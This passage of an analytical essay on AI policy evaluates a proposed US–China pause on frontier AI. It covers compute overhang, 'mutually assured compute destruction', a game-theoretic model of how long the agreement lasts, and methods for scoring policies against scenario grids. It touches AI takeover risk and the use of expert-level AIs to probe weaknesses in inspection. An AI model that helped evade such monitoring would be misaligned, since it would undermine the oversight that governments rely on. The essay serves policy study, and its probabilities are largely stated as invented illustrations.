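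American compute grows about 4,400-fold over the decade and Chinese compute 25,000-fold. At Forethought's rate, if takeoff came in 2040 instead of 2030, it would be about 350 times as fast in the United States and about 1,200 times as fast in China. Forethought worries that a Chinese victory in such a race could put the whole world under one dictator. It still thinks the plan would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would raise the risk of Chinese domination.

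### How dangerous AI would be without the deal

People can agree on all these numbers and still disagree about whether the compute built up during the pause is a good reason to reject the plan. Forethought compares two views of what would happen without a deal. In the first, takeoff is already 99% likely to cause human extinction, so making it a hundred times as fast can't make things much worse. In the second, a shortage of compute would prevent a fast takeoff, and the risk of extinction is only 10%. The plan would end that shortage, and if the deal then collapsed, the plan would have caused the fast takeoff it was meant to prevent.

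The difference is easier to see with numbers. The AI Futures Project itself estimates about a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously deteriorate in its first ten years. Suppose, then, that the deal is as likely to collapse as to last. The chances of catastrophe here are invented, apart from Forethought's 99% and 10%:

| View of AI risk | No deal | Deal lasts | Deal collapses | Average with the deal |
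|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 99% | 20% | 100% | 60% |
| Optimistic | 10% | 2% | 50% | 26% |

The pessimist should support the deal if its chance of collapse is below about 99%, and the optimist only if it is below about 17%.

These numbers may make the plan look worse than it is, because they don't count the research done before a collapse. If the deal broke down in 2037, researchers would have had seven years to work on alignment, two of them with the help of expert-level AI. Even a very fast takeoff might then be less dangerous than the one they would have faced in 2030. If the deal collapsed earlier, less compute would have built up, but researchers would also have learned less.

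### Destroying the compute

AI 2040 acknowledges this problem and proposes making the new compute easy to destroy, an arrangement it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Chips in American data centers would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running, and Chinese chips would need messages from the United States. In case someone tampered with the electronics, the United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, where China could easily seize them, and China would build its own in Canada.

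If the deal collapsed, each country would probably wreck its own data centers before the other could take them. The two countries would keep some chips in "cold storage", in the same proportions as before the deal. Kokotajlo calls the arrangement a fail-safe and says governments could carry out the plan without it, though at greater risk. Without it, governments might launch missiles out of fear at data centers on each other's soil, and he hopes the arrangement would be less likely than such attacks to start a world war.

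For this to work, governments would have to notice cheating very quickly. If takeoff lasted a few days, an inspector who needed a week to confirm a violation would be too late. A cheating country could also copy its models and algorithms to a safe place before it lost its data centers, and use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the inspection system. Forethought suggests training AIs everywhere to refuse such work, though it admits that the people improving the system would need AIs to look for the same weaknesses.

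Even if inspectors arrived quickly, they might not agree on what they had seen. In an exchange with the AI Futures Project, a critic of the plan points out that radar can detect a nuclear launch, but there would be no equally clear sign that an AI takeoff had started. Governments would have to rely on experts, who often disagree. The plan also has no formal procedure for settling disputes. In the story, an argument over whether to allow AI that learns on the job ends with the two countries' presidents yelling at each other until they reach a compromise.

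The critic adds that a government might destroy the compute for reasons unrelated to takeoff, such as having an economy that depends less on chips than its rival's. The AI Futures Project replies that it would welcome better rules, but that openness and mutual destruction would improve on the present situation even if countries had to handle disputes as they came up.

Forethought's greatest worry is that nobody would go through with the destruction. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks, but here it would protect the cheater, because a country that destroyed its rival's data centers would lose its own. China would have another reason to hold back, since its compute would fall from about half of America's to a tenth. Governments would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheater could soon rebuild its data centers. AI 2040 expects these factories and robots to make up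 most of the economy by then.

Suppose a government would lose 60% of everything it valued by destroying the new chips, but doing so would end the danger completely. It should destroy them only if it thought there was more than a 60% chance that it would lose everything by letting the cheater continue. This threshold rises as the economy comes to depend more on the chips. The threat to destroy them is therefore most believable from governments that think takeoff is extremely dangerous, and on that view the extra compute built up during the pause matters least.

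Forethought's possible fix is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a mistake would be disastrous. If the chance of a false alarm were 1% each year, the chance of at least one over a decade would be nearly 10%.

The plan aims to bring more countries to the frontier, which would also make the arrangement harder to maintain. Forethought gives the example of Europe catching up and building some of its data centers within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could then no longer destroy all of Europe's compute alone. It would have to trust China to help, and China might instead join Europe in racing.

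### Freezing hardware instead

Governments could avoid building up compute during a pause by freezing hardware and letting software improve slowly. Forethought leans toward this option. If governments banned new AI chips and chip factories in 2030 and the deal collapsed in 2040, nobody would have more compute for a takeoff than they had when the ban began.

They would also lose the benefits of extra compute. Developers would find it harder to use designs that were safe but inefficient, and might have to turn to neuralese earlier. Progress would also depend on algorithms, which are easier to steal than chips. Forethought thinks governments could limit the damage by favoring algorithms that work only at very large scale, and by designing chips and software to fit each other so closely that stolen software would run badly on other hardware.

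Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, but it would start with software because governments could reverse that choice more easily. If they found they couldn't align neuralese models, they could lift the freeze and build more data centers, although this would take a while. If they started with hardware and then found they couldn't rely on mutual destruction, they would have to persuade companies and citizens to give up enormously valuable equipment.

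This is a good argument for a freeze as long as governments can also control software. At the start of takeoff, AI may speed up its own development through better software alone, so a freeze on chips could leave the most urgent danger in place. To control software, inspectors would have to judge how fast research was moving, which is much harder than counting chips. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks heavy restrictions on the supply of compute might gain 15 to 30 years on their own. That looks optimistic given how little compute many of the innovations in Barnett's study needed.

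A freeze would also affect the number of leading developers. It would hold China at a tenth of America's compute, so China would be less likely to win a race if the deal collapsed, but it would also have less reason to sign. Alexander expects China to accept Plan A partly because it is losing the race and would do better with an enforced tie.

### How long an agreement can last

Even if nobody would really destroy the compute, governments could still respond to cheating by restarting their own programs. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* estimates how long an agreement could survive on that threat alone.

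In Gan's model, one country leads and another follows six months behind. The follower's progress comes from two sources:

follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × gap

The gap is the difference in capability between the two countries, and δ is the share of it that the follower closes each month by picking up the leader's methods. Gan calls this diffusion and sets δ at 10.6%. It accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy as it gets closer. With own research at a constant speed *a*, it catches up in

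ln(1 + δ × gap / a) / δ months

In the full model, which also allows for growing compute and better AI, the follower needs 12 months to make up its six-month lag.

If both countries pause, the leader's visible lead stays the same but compute doubles every six months, so the follower's own research would go faster the later it started cheating. Over two years, this cuts the leader's time to respond by more than half.

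Gan then works out whether the two governments would keep to the agreement. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats and isn't caught in time, it gets 3.2 and the government that complied gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheater in time, the other country restarts its program and both get 1.0. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%.

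If inspectors would uncover a secret program at an average rate of *m* times a month, and have *w* months to do it, they succeed with probability 1 − e^(−mw). To reach 32%, they need

m ≥ 0.383 / w

But each country loses 27 × m to monitoring and gains only 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it will accept an m of at most 1.5 / 27 = 0.056. Both conditions hold only when w is at least 6.9 months.

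| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Payoff from complying, after paying for monitoring | Payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | 1.00 |

In Gan's example of a 36-month pause, catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and after that the governments would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, they could cooperate until month 31.8, when a cheater could no longer catch up before the pause ended. If it cost twice as much, they would never sign. With a two-month delay between discovering a violation and restarting, cooperation would last only until month 10.9. If the agreement also committed both countries to the same safety research, cooperation would be worth more to them and could last until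 month 25.5.

Even while cooperation lasts, inspectors would miss most cheaters. With just enough monitoring to make cheating unprofitable on average, a secret program would still succeed 68% of the time. Lowering that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

### What Gan assumes

Month 18.9 is a result of the model's assumptions, not a forecast. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and says that no evidence guides the national values behind the payoffs. He also assumed a growth rate for compute and that the follower would always have 12 months to respond to a secret program by the leader. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project, and the 81% for diffusion comes from fitting the model to those judgments, not from measuring how ideas spread.

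Another assumption is that falling behind, even temporarily, means losing. In Gan's model, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches expert-level AI first if it restarts on schedule after 36 months. Cheating therefore helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for gaining a military advantage.

The payoffs also assume that governments expect less danger than in the rest of Gan's scenario, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. If they expected that much danger, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so the threat to restart would not deter cheating. It would take about six months of safety research to make a race survivable enough for the threat to be believable, so the agreement would work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

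The conclusion that response time shrinks is better supported than any of these dates. It requires only that compute keeps growing during the pause and that more compute speeds up secret research, both of which are true of Plan A.

### Gan's clock and the five-year pause

Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months, much longer than 18.9 or even 31.8 months, but Gan's example differs from the plan in two important ways. Compute grows more slowly during the plan's pause, at about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year compared with 0.6 in Gan's example, which gives governments more time. But the two countries would also be much more alike under the plan, because companies publish their research and China gets a larger share of the chips, and this similarity gives governments less time.

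If the countries had equal capability and compute, a cheater would be ahead from the first day, so Gan asks how big a secret lead would have to be to be decisive. If a decisive lead is twelve months of full-speed progress, the agreement lasts 12.4 months at Gan's rate of compute growth. At the plan's rate, it lasts about 32 months, a little over half of the planned five-year pause. It would last the full five years only if compute grew by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, the slowest rate in the plan's range.

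Sharing chips and algorithms spreads power more widely and gives China a reason to sign, but it also makes the pause harder to keep. If the pause fails, takeoff will be faster and superintelligence will arrive earlier than the plan intends. An analyst who scored the plan's effects separately would miss this conflict.

### Where the plan ends up on a grid

Plan A starts in a cell with short timelines, fast takeoff and a few American companies in the lead. Suppose that it either lasts or collapses in 2037, two years into the pause:

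| | Superintelligence arrives | Takeoff | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 2030 | About a year or less | American companies, with China months behind |
| The deal lasts | 2040 or later | About ten years, including the pause | Companies in many countries |
| The deal collapses and the new compute survives | 2037 | Days or weeks | Several countries at first, perhaps one winner |
| The deal collapses and governments destroy the new compute | Uncertain | Slower, but starting from expert-level AI | The United States in chips, nobody in algorithms |

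AI 2040 proposes mutual destruction to bring the world close to where it was in 2030, but the bottom row isn't a full return. Everyone would still have the published algorithms, and countries might have saved copies of their expert-level models. If destroying the compute would bring the risk in the optimist's example back down to 10%, destruction would have to succeed in four out of five collapses just to make the deal no worse than having no deal.

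The plan's effect on timelines depends on which milestone they are measured to. The plan delays superintelligence by ten years but hardly delays the Automated Coder, because the deal takes effect just before takeoff. An analyst who measured timelines to the Automated Coder would leave the plan in the short-timelines column and record nearly all of its effect as a longer takeoff.

Averaging the outcomes would be a worse mistake. If a ten-year takeoff and a one-week takeoff are equally likely, the average is about five years, which seems fairly slow and manageable. But the actual takeoff would either last twice that long or end within a week, before most governments could meet.

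## Redoing the screen with policies that move the world

When a policy's possible outcomes differ as much as Plan A's, an analyst should score each one separately before averaging them. In an invented example, timelines are short, and slow and fast takeoff are equally likely. The risk of catastrophe is 30% if takeoff is slow and 60% if it is fast, or 45% overall. A government pause in frontier development would cut the risk to 10% if it held, but raise it to 80% if it collapsed after compute had piled up. Neither outcome fits the original grid, which has short timelines in both columns.

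### Define the axes without the policy

Every column heading needs a date and an assumption about policy. Instead of "short timelines", the analyst could write "Automated Coder before 2030 if governments adopt no limits on AI beyond those in force in December 2026". The headings for takeoff speed and the number of leading developers need the same condition.

Climate researchers have had to deal with this problem because policy can change emissions so much. *A new scenario framework for climate change research* (Kriegler, Edmonds and colleagues, 2014) separates policy assumptions from reference pathways, which describe population, economic growth and other social trends in a world with no climate policy. Researchers then add the policy assumptions, such as which countries cut emissions, when they start and what obstacles they face. This lets them compare the same society with and without a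 policy.

It can be hard to tell whether a policy belongs in the baseline. A government might require utilities to use renewable energy to reduce fuel imports, and later tighten the rule to cut emissions. Kriegler and colleagues ask whether the government would have adopted the rule, at the same strictness, in a world without climate policy. By this test, the original rule belongs in the baseline and the tightening counts as climate policy. Similarly, existing US chip export controls belong in the baseline, but extra controls meant to stop countries from evading a pause are part of the pause.

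A baseline with no climate policy soon stops matching the real world. Europe, for example, already has a carbon market. Kriegler and colleagues therefore suggest adding a minimal package of existing policies to the baseline, though they leave open whether it should include laws that schedule future measures.

The newest climate scenarios no longer include worlds without climate policy (Hausfather 2026, *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*). The medium scenario extends the policies in force in 2025, and others explore what happens if governments strengthen or weaken them. Van Vuuren (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, lists climate policy among the reasons why the highest emissions in the previous set are no longer plausible, along with cheaper renewable energy and recent emission trends.

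AI policy analysts should probably follow the newer practice and use the rules in force on a given date as their baseline, because they can look those rules up but can't observe a world without AI policy. They will need to update the baseline often, since US rules on chip exports changed twice in 2026. Under this baseline, repealing a rule counts as a policy, and analysts should screen it like any other.

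The baseline also has to leave some things out, and the analyst should say which. Van Vuuren's scenarios assume climate change does no damage to society, because other researchers study the damage afterward. An AI baseline with no new policy assumes governments would do nothing even after a serious accident. That is unrealistic but a clear starting point, and a law that governments would pass only after an accident can have its own row.

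### List the policy's routes to each axis

Next, the analyst writes down every way the policy could change each axis. For the pause, the list might look like this:

| Axis | How the pause could change it |
|---|---|
| Timelines | Longer, because labs stop their largest training runs and some investors leave |
| Takeoff speed | Faster afterward, if chips pile up and researchers keep finding better algorithms |
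| Number of leading developers | More, if followers catch up while the leaders wait; only one, if a secret project gets far ahead |

The analyst can drop any route that is clearly too weak to outweigh the policy's direct benefit.

Robust decision making, a method associated with the research organization RAND, is a good way to organize the rest. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes it as running the analysis backward, starting with a proposed decision and testing it against many possible futures. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), RAND researchers Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes tried the method on environmental sustainability. They sorted their material into policies, measures of success, uncertainties outside the decision-makers' control, and the relationships connecting the three.

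Their study could easily have made the same mistake as an AI grid. One of their outside uncertainties is how fast innovation reduces the pollution from each unit of economic output, yet the policy they test is a tax meant to speed this up. They therefore also list the policy's cost and effectiveness as uncertainties. An analyst can treat the pause the same way. How fast takeoff would be without a pause is one uncertainty, and how much each year of pausing would speed it up is another. Governments control neither, even though they can change how fast takeoff turns out to be.

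Burton, Nijsse and Salter (2025), in *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition*, do something similar with the price of solar power. Policy affects the price, because solar panels get cheaper as companies install more of them. The price therefore can't be an outside uncertainty in their model, but the percentage by which it falls each time capacity doubles can be. They list such inputs separately from policies, then test policy packages for India across thousands of scenarios. Packages that partly phased out some power sources were more robust to the main uncertainties, although long construction times still hindered them.

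The sustainability study leaves out how one region's policies might affect another region's choices. AI analysts can't do the same, because China's response to an American AI policy may matter more than anything else on the list.

### Fill in the transition table

A transition table gives the chances of moving from each starting cell to each other cell under each policy. The pause needs separate rows for holding, leaking and collapsing, because these outcomes lead to very different worlds. In a leak, most developers stop, but a secret project continues and reaches advanced AI first. Suppose a leak carries a 50% risk of catastrophe.

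| Policy and what happens | Chance | Where the world ends up | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause, slow takeoff | 50% | Short timelines, slow takeoff | 30% |
| No pause, fast takeoff | 50% | Short timelines, fast takeoff | 60% |
| Pause holds | 45% | Long timelines, slow takeoff | 10% |
| Pause leaks | 20% | Medium timelines, one secret leader | 50% |
| Pause collapses | 35% | Medium timelines, very fast takeoff | 80% |

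The pause is slightly better, with a risk of 42.5% against 45%. An analyst who counted leaks as collapses would put the pause's risk at 48.5% and reject it, while one who counted them as successes would put it at 34.5% and think the choice was easy.

This table uses the same three rows for the pause whether takeoff would otherwise have been slow or fast. That is fine if the pause is equally likely to hold in both cases. If governments would take a pause more seriously when they expected a fast takeoff, each starting cell would need its own set of rows.

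All three rows for the pause lead to cells that weren't on the original grid. To find such cells, the analyst can use the RAND study's rule that an ideal set of futures would include every plausible one in which at least one of the policies might fail. People who oppose a policy are a good source of such futures, since they have usually thought about how it would go wrong.

Some combinations can also be removed from the grid. Kriegler and colleagues point out that a world of rival blocs could hardly have a global carbon market. Similarly, a worldwide pause can't hold while the United States and China openly race to build superintelligence.

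### Score the path as well as the destination

Two worlds can end up in the same cell after very different histories. In two of the new climate scenarios, for example, the world's net carbon dioxide emissions are below zero in 2100. But Hausfather estimates that warming reaches 1.8°C in the scenario with low emissions throughout and 2.8°C in the one where governments wait until the second half of the century to cut emissions. The world emits nearly four times as much carbon dioxide along the way in the second scenario.

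Long AI timelines likewise have different implications when they result from a pause than when research stalls on its own. To distinguish the two cases, the analyst can record the compute, algorithms, safety knowledge, and rival capabilities that have accumulated by the time the world reaches the cell.

The path to a safer cell can also do harm. Governments might go to war over a suspected violation of the pause, and people would wait longer for any medicines that advanced AI could discover. These harms count even if the pause holds and the world reaches that cell.

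### Find the break-even values

Leave leaks aside, so that the pause either holds or collapses. If *p* is its chance of holding, the risk of catastrophe is

10% × p + 80% × (1 − p) = 80% − 70% × p

This is below the baseline of 45% only if *p* is above 50%. In general, the chance of holding has to exceed

(risk after a collapse − baseline risk) ÷ (risk after a collapse − risk if the pause holds)

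Changing one input at a time shows how much the answer depends on each:

| Change to the example | Chance of holding needed |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A collapse gives a 60% risk instead of 80% | 30% |
| A collapse gives a 90% risk | 56% |
| A pause that holds gives a 20% risk instead of 10% | 58% |
| Enforcing the pause adds 3.5 points of risk either way | 55% |
| Without a pause, fast takeoff is 80% likely | 37% |
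| Without a pause, fast takeoff is 20% likely | 63% |

If the analyst thinks the pause has a 55% chance of holding, the risk is 41.5%, and the pause looks slightly better than doing nothing. But if a collapse gives a risk of 88% instead of 80%, the total rises to 45.1% and the pause becomes slightly worse. Nobody can estimate the risk after a collapse to within eight points, especially when estimates of how long takeoff would then last range from hours to weeks. The analyst therefore shouldn't report that the pause won. It is more honest to say that the pause is worth trying if its odds of holding are clearly better than even, and to list which inputs would change that conclusion.

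The break-even value also depends on how fast takeoff would be without a pause. The pause needs a 71% chance of holding if takeoff would be slow, because there is less risk to remove, but only 29% if it would be fast. With a 50% chance of holding, the pause makes no difference on average, but it lowers the risk by 15 points in the fast case and raises it by 15 in the slow one. Governments that could learn in time which case they were in should pause only if takeoff would be fast.

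This approach may also suit analysts who dislike putting probabilities on the future. Van Vuuren assigns none to the climate scenarios, because doing so would require subjective judgments that researchers in the field don't widely share. An analyst with the same concern about the pause can give its break-even value and let readers judge how likely the pause is to hold. The analyst would still have to estimate the three risks.

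### Screen policies in combination

Now suppose that governments also freeze chip production during the pause, so that no compute piles up. If a collapse then merely restores the original 45%, the total risk is

45% − 35% × p

Any chance of holding is now enough for the pause to help. With even odds of holding, the risk is 27.5%.

An analyst who screened the two policies separately would miss their combined effect. At even odds, the pause alone leaves the risk at 45%. Suppose a freeze alone would also leave it there, because labs already have enough chips for a dangerous takeoff. Each policy then seems useless on its own, but together they cut the risk by 17.5 percentage points.

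The freeze might make the pause less likely to hold, for example because chipmakers lobby against it or China sees less reason to cooperate. A pause with a 60% chance of holding and no freeze gives a risk of 38%, and so does a pause with a freeze and only a 20% chance of holding. In this case, the freeze is worth adding unless it lowers the pause's chance of holding from 60% to below 20%.

However, the claim that any chance is enough assumes that a collapse would return the risk to exactly 45%. If researchers kept finding better algorithms during the pause, the risk after a collapse might be 50% even with no new chips. The pause would then need a 12.5% chance of holding. If they made progress on alignment instead, the risk after a collapse could fall below 45%, and even a pause that was certain to collapse would be worthwhile.

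The sustainability study compares policies by their regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy would have done there. A robust policy has small regret across a wide range of futures. The calculation is easy here if the futures are "the pause would hold" and "the pause would collapse", and if the freeze doesn't change which of them is true:

| Policy | Regret if the pause would hold | Regret if it would collapse |
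|---|---|---|
| No pause | 35 points | 0 |
| Pause only | 0 | 35 points |
| Pause and chip freeze | 0 | 0 |

The combination is the robust choice, and the analyst can see this without probabilities. But there could also be a future in which the pause would hold only without a freeze. The combination would have a regret of 35 points in that future, so the analyst would need to know how likely it was.

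Policies can also be combined using Assumption-Based Planning, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes describe in their work on robust decision making. It includes actions that shape the future, actions that hedge against bad futures, and signposts that warn when a plan needs to change. In the example, the pause is meant to shape the future and the chip freeze is a hedge. A signpost might be inspectors losing access to a data center. Governments could agree in advance that if this happened, every country would limit its research compute for six months. A pause with that rule is a different policy from a plain pause, so it should have its own rows in the table.

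Five policies can be combined in 31 ways, counting each policy alone, so checking every combination quickly becomes impractical. Analysts can start with pairs in which one policy limits a side effect of the other, such as export controls and a pacing rule that binds only American labs.

### Ask forecasters about each row

The usual kind of forecast is little help in estimating the chances in a transition table. In their 2026 RAND review of forecasts of artificial general intelligence, Sarma and colleagues say that decision-makers have made little use of forecasts partly because the forecasts don't show how decisions affect outcomes. Someone who learns that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under a different diplomatic or investment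 strategy. An analyst can turn each row of a transition table into such questions.

They also point out that forecasts can change what they predict. A forecast of rapid progress can attract money and talent, which may speed up AI development, while a forecast of slower progress may slow it. Moore's Law, the prediction that chips would keep improving at a steady pace, began as an observation but became a target that chip companies planned around, because each expected to fall behind if it missed the target. Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

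Forecasts about a pause could work the same way. If a respected group announced that a pause was 80% likely to collapse within two years, each government would have more reason to prepare secretly for the collapse, and those preparations would make a collapse more likely. An analyst who plans to publish the chance that a pause will hold should consider whether governments will react to the forecast.

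Sarma and colleagues divide policies into those useful on any timeline, such as building government expertise in testing AI, and those that make sense only on some timelines, such as strict safety requirements in the near term. This division works well for building expertise, which hardly affects timelines, takeoff speed or the number of leading developers, but less well for a pause, which changes the timelines it is judged against.

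Even conditional forecasts can mislead, because they reflect what a policy's adoption reveals about the situation as well as what the policy causes. In *Conditional Markets*, Hanson describes a prediction market in which traders bet on whether there will be a war if a government moves its troops, and whether there will be one if it doesn't. Moving troops could look dangerous from the prices just because governments tend to do it when war is already likely. Hanson lists this "decision selection bias" among the potential problems. *Prediction market does not imply causation*, by dynomight, compares it to the problems of observational studies, in which researchers can't control who gets a treatment.

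Conditional forecasts about pauses can also mislead because people tend to ask about pauses that succeed. Suppose half of all possible worlds are cooperative, with a 25% risk of catastrophe if there is no pause, and half are hostile, with a 65% risk. The average is 45%, as before. A pause would hold only in the cooperative worlds, where it would cut the risk to 10%. Forecasters asked about "a pause that lasts ten years" would correctly answer 10%. The pause removes 15 points of risk in the cooperative worlds, but comparing 10% with the 45% average makes it seem to remove 35, because those worlds were already safer than average. And if some way were found to make a pause hold in hostile worlds, the risk there might not fall to 10%.

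If governments chose policies by lottery, conditional forecasts would show what the policies cause. A funder could do this for small grants, but nobody will toss a coin over an international pause. The next best thing is to fix what forecasters may assume about the circumstances. An analyst could ask them the following:

- If the United States and China signed a five-year pause next week, with no new accident or breakthrough before then, what is the chance that it would still be in force after three years?
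- If it collapsed at that point, how much more compute would the leading lab have than today?
- With that much compute, how long would takeoff last?

A signing next week would still suggest that the two governments knew something the forecasters didn't. The analyst can check for this by asking the forecasters whether their answers would change if a coin toss had decided whether the governments signed. Splitting the question up also makes disagreements easier to understand, because it can show that two forecasters agree on how dangerous a collapse would be and disagree only about how likely it is.

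### Signs that a screen left this out

Most published scenarios weren't designed to screen policies that could change them. CFG, for example, built its AI scenarios from nine yes-or-no features, chosen to be as causally independent as possible. One is whether at least 20 countries, including the United States and China, adopt a binding agreement that restricts AI development above some threshold. Nobody can fairly test such an agreement against these scenarios, because some of them already include it. The agreement would also influence several other features, such as whether AI speeds up AI research and how far the United States leads China.

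CFG allowed for some of these connections in its scenarios. Compute growth starts at 2.5-fold a year in the slowest scenario and 3.5-fold in the fastest. In "Unstable Pause", competition eventually drives a return to larger training runs, and CFG says the result may resemble its Arms Race or Takeoff scenarios. Most grids don't include this kind of move from one cell to another. CFG chose not to assign probabilities, so an analyst could use its scenarios as destinations in a transition table but would have to estimate the probabilities.

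Someone judging a published screen can look for these signs:

- The column headings don't say whether the forecasts behind them assume any new policy.
- Every policy faces the same chances of slow and fast takeoff, including policies meant to change takeoff speed.
- One of the axes is a policy, or something that one of the policies would directly decide.
- A policy gets its best score in a cell that it would move the world out of, as a moratorium does under short timelines.
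- The policy either works or never happens, with no row for leaking or collapse.
- Timelines and takeoff speed share an axis, so the grid has no place for a long delay followed by a fast takeoff.
- The analyst scored every policy alone, although governments would probably adopt some of them together.
- The chances come from conditional forecasts, but nobody explains what would have led governments to adopt the policy.
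- The screen ends with a ranking but doesn't show what would reverse it.

Most of these are harmless for a policy that barely affects the axes, such as the finance ministry's income tax. For a pause or an export control, a reader with only a few minutes can find the cell where the policy scores best and ask whether the world would still be in that cell a year after governments adopted the policy.
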